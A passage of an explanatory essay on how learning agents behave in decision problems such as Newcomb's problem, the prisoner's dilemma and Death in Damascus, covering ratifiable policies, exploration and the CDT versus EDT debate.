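| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

In every row, taking both boxes brings 5 more than taking one, so the learner does it more and more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner's average falls. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5, although always taking one would bring 10.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it ever selects has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a learner settles on is ratifiable, provided that the learner comes to choose only the acts it rates highest and its ratings become accurate. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. When a learner plays a symmetric game against a copy with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form an equilibrium,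 so in the prisoner's dilemma it can settle only on defecting.

A learner that stops exploring can escape this result. If it always takes one box, it never finds out what taking both would bring, so nothing in its experience will lead it to change. Other learners never settle on a policy. When Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner always favours one act and tries the others only occasionally, so it can't settle on an even split. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts in which a learner that mixes its acts more smoothly almost surely never settles.

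They think such environments are common. A driverless car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days might have fewer accidents on those days without taking much longer. But if it always drove carefully, other drivers would learn they could cut in front of it. Its journeys would then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit would disappear. An experiment that varies the car's behavior from day to day can't show how people would respond to a different policy.

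If the predictor instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem, as Bell and colleagues note. With the usual prizes and a reliable predictor, a learner that tries both acts learns to take one box, because that pays far more on average. This may be why standard learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) arrived at the act with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The same type of learner can therefore act as CDT recommends with one predictor and as EDT recommends with another.

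The source of the rewards matters too. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that seek a high score from an overseer, who bases it on the expected value of what the agent did. Both the decision theory the agent uses to pursue the score and the one the overseer uses to calculate it then affect the agent's behaviour. Which of the two describes that behaviour depends on the situation.

An agent can get better results with a predictor that reads its policy by comparing whole policies, as Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent did. But they had to specify how the prediction depends on the agent's policy.

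The learners use one learning rule throughout, even though the advice they appear to follow varies with the predictor, so their change of behaviour gives the environment-relative view less support than it seems to. When the predictor reads policies, the rule leads them to take the $1,000, which is the worse of the two fixed policies, whereas Topper's simulation favours leaving it. The simulation compares agents that already have different theories when the predictor examines them, while a learner compares its own acts as its policy stays almost the same. These are roughly the two experiments that Greene said decision theorists have to choose between. Each process measures success by one side's standard, so neither can show which side is right.
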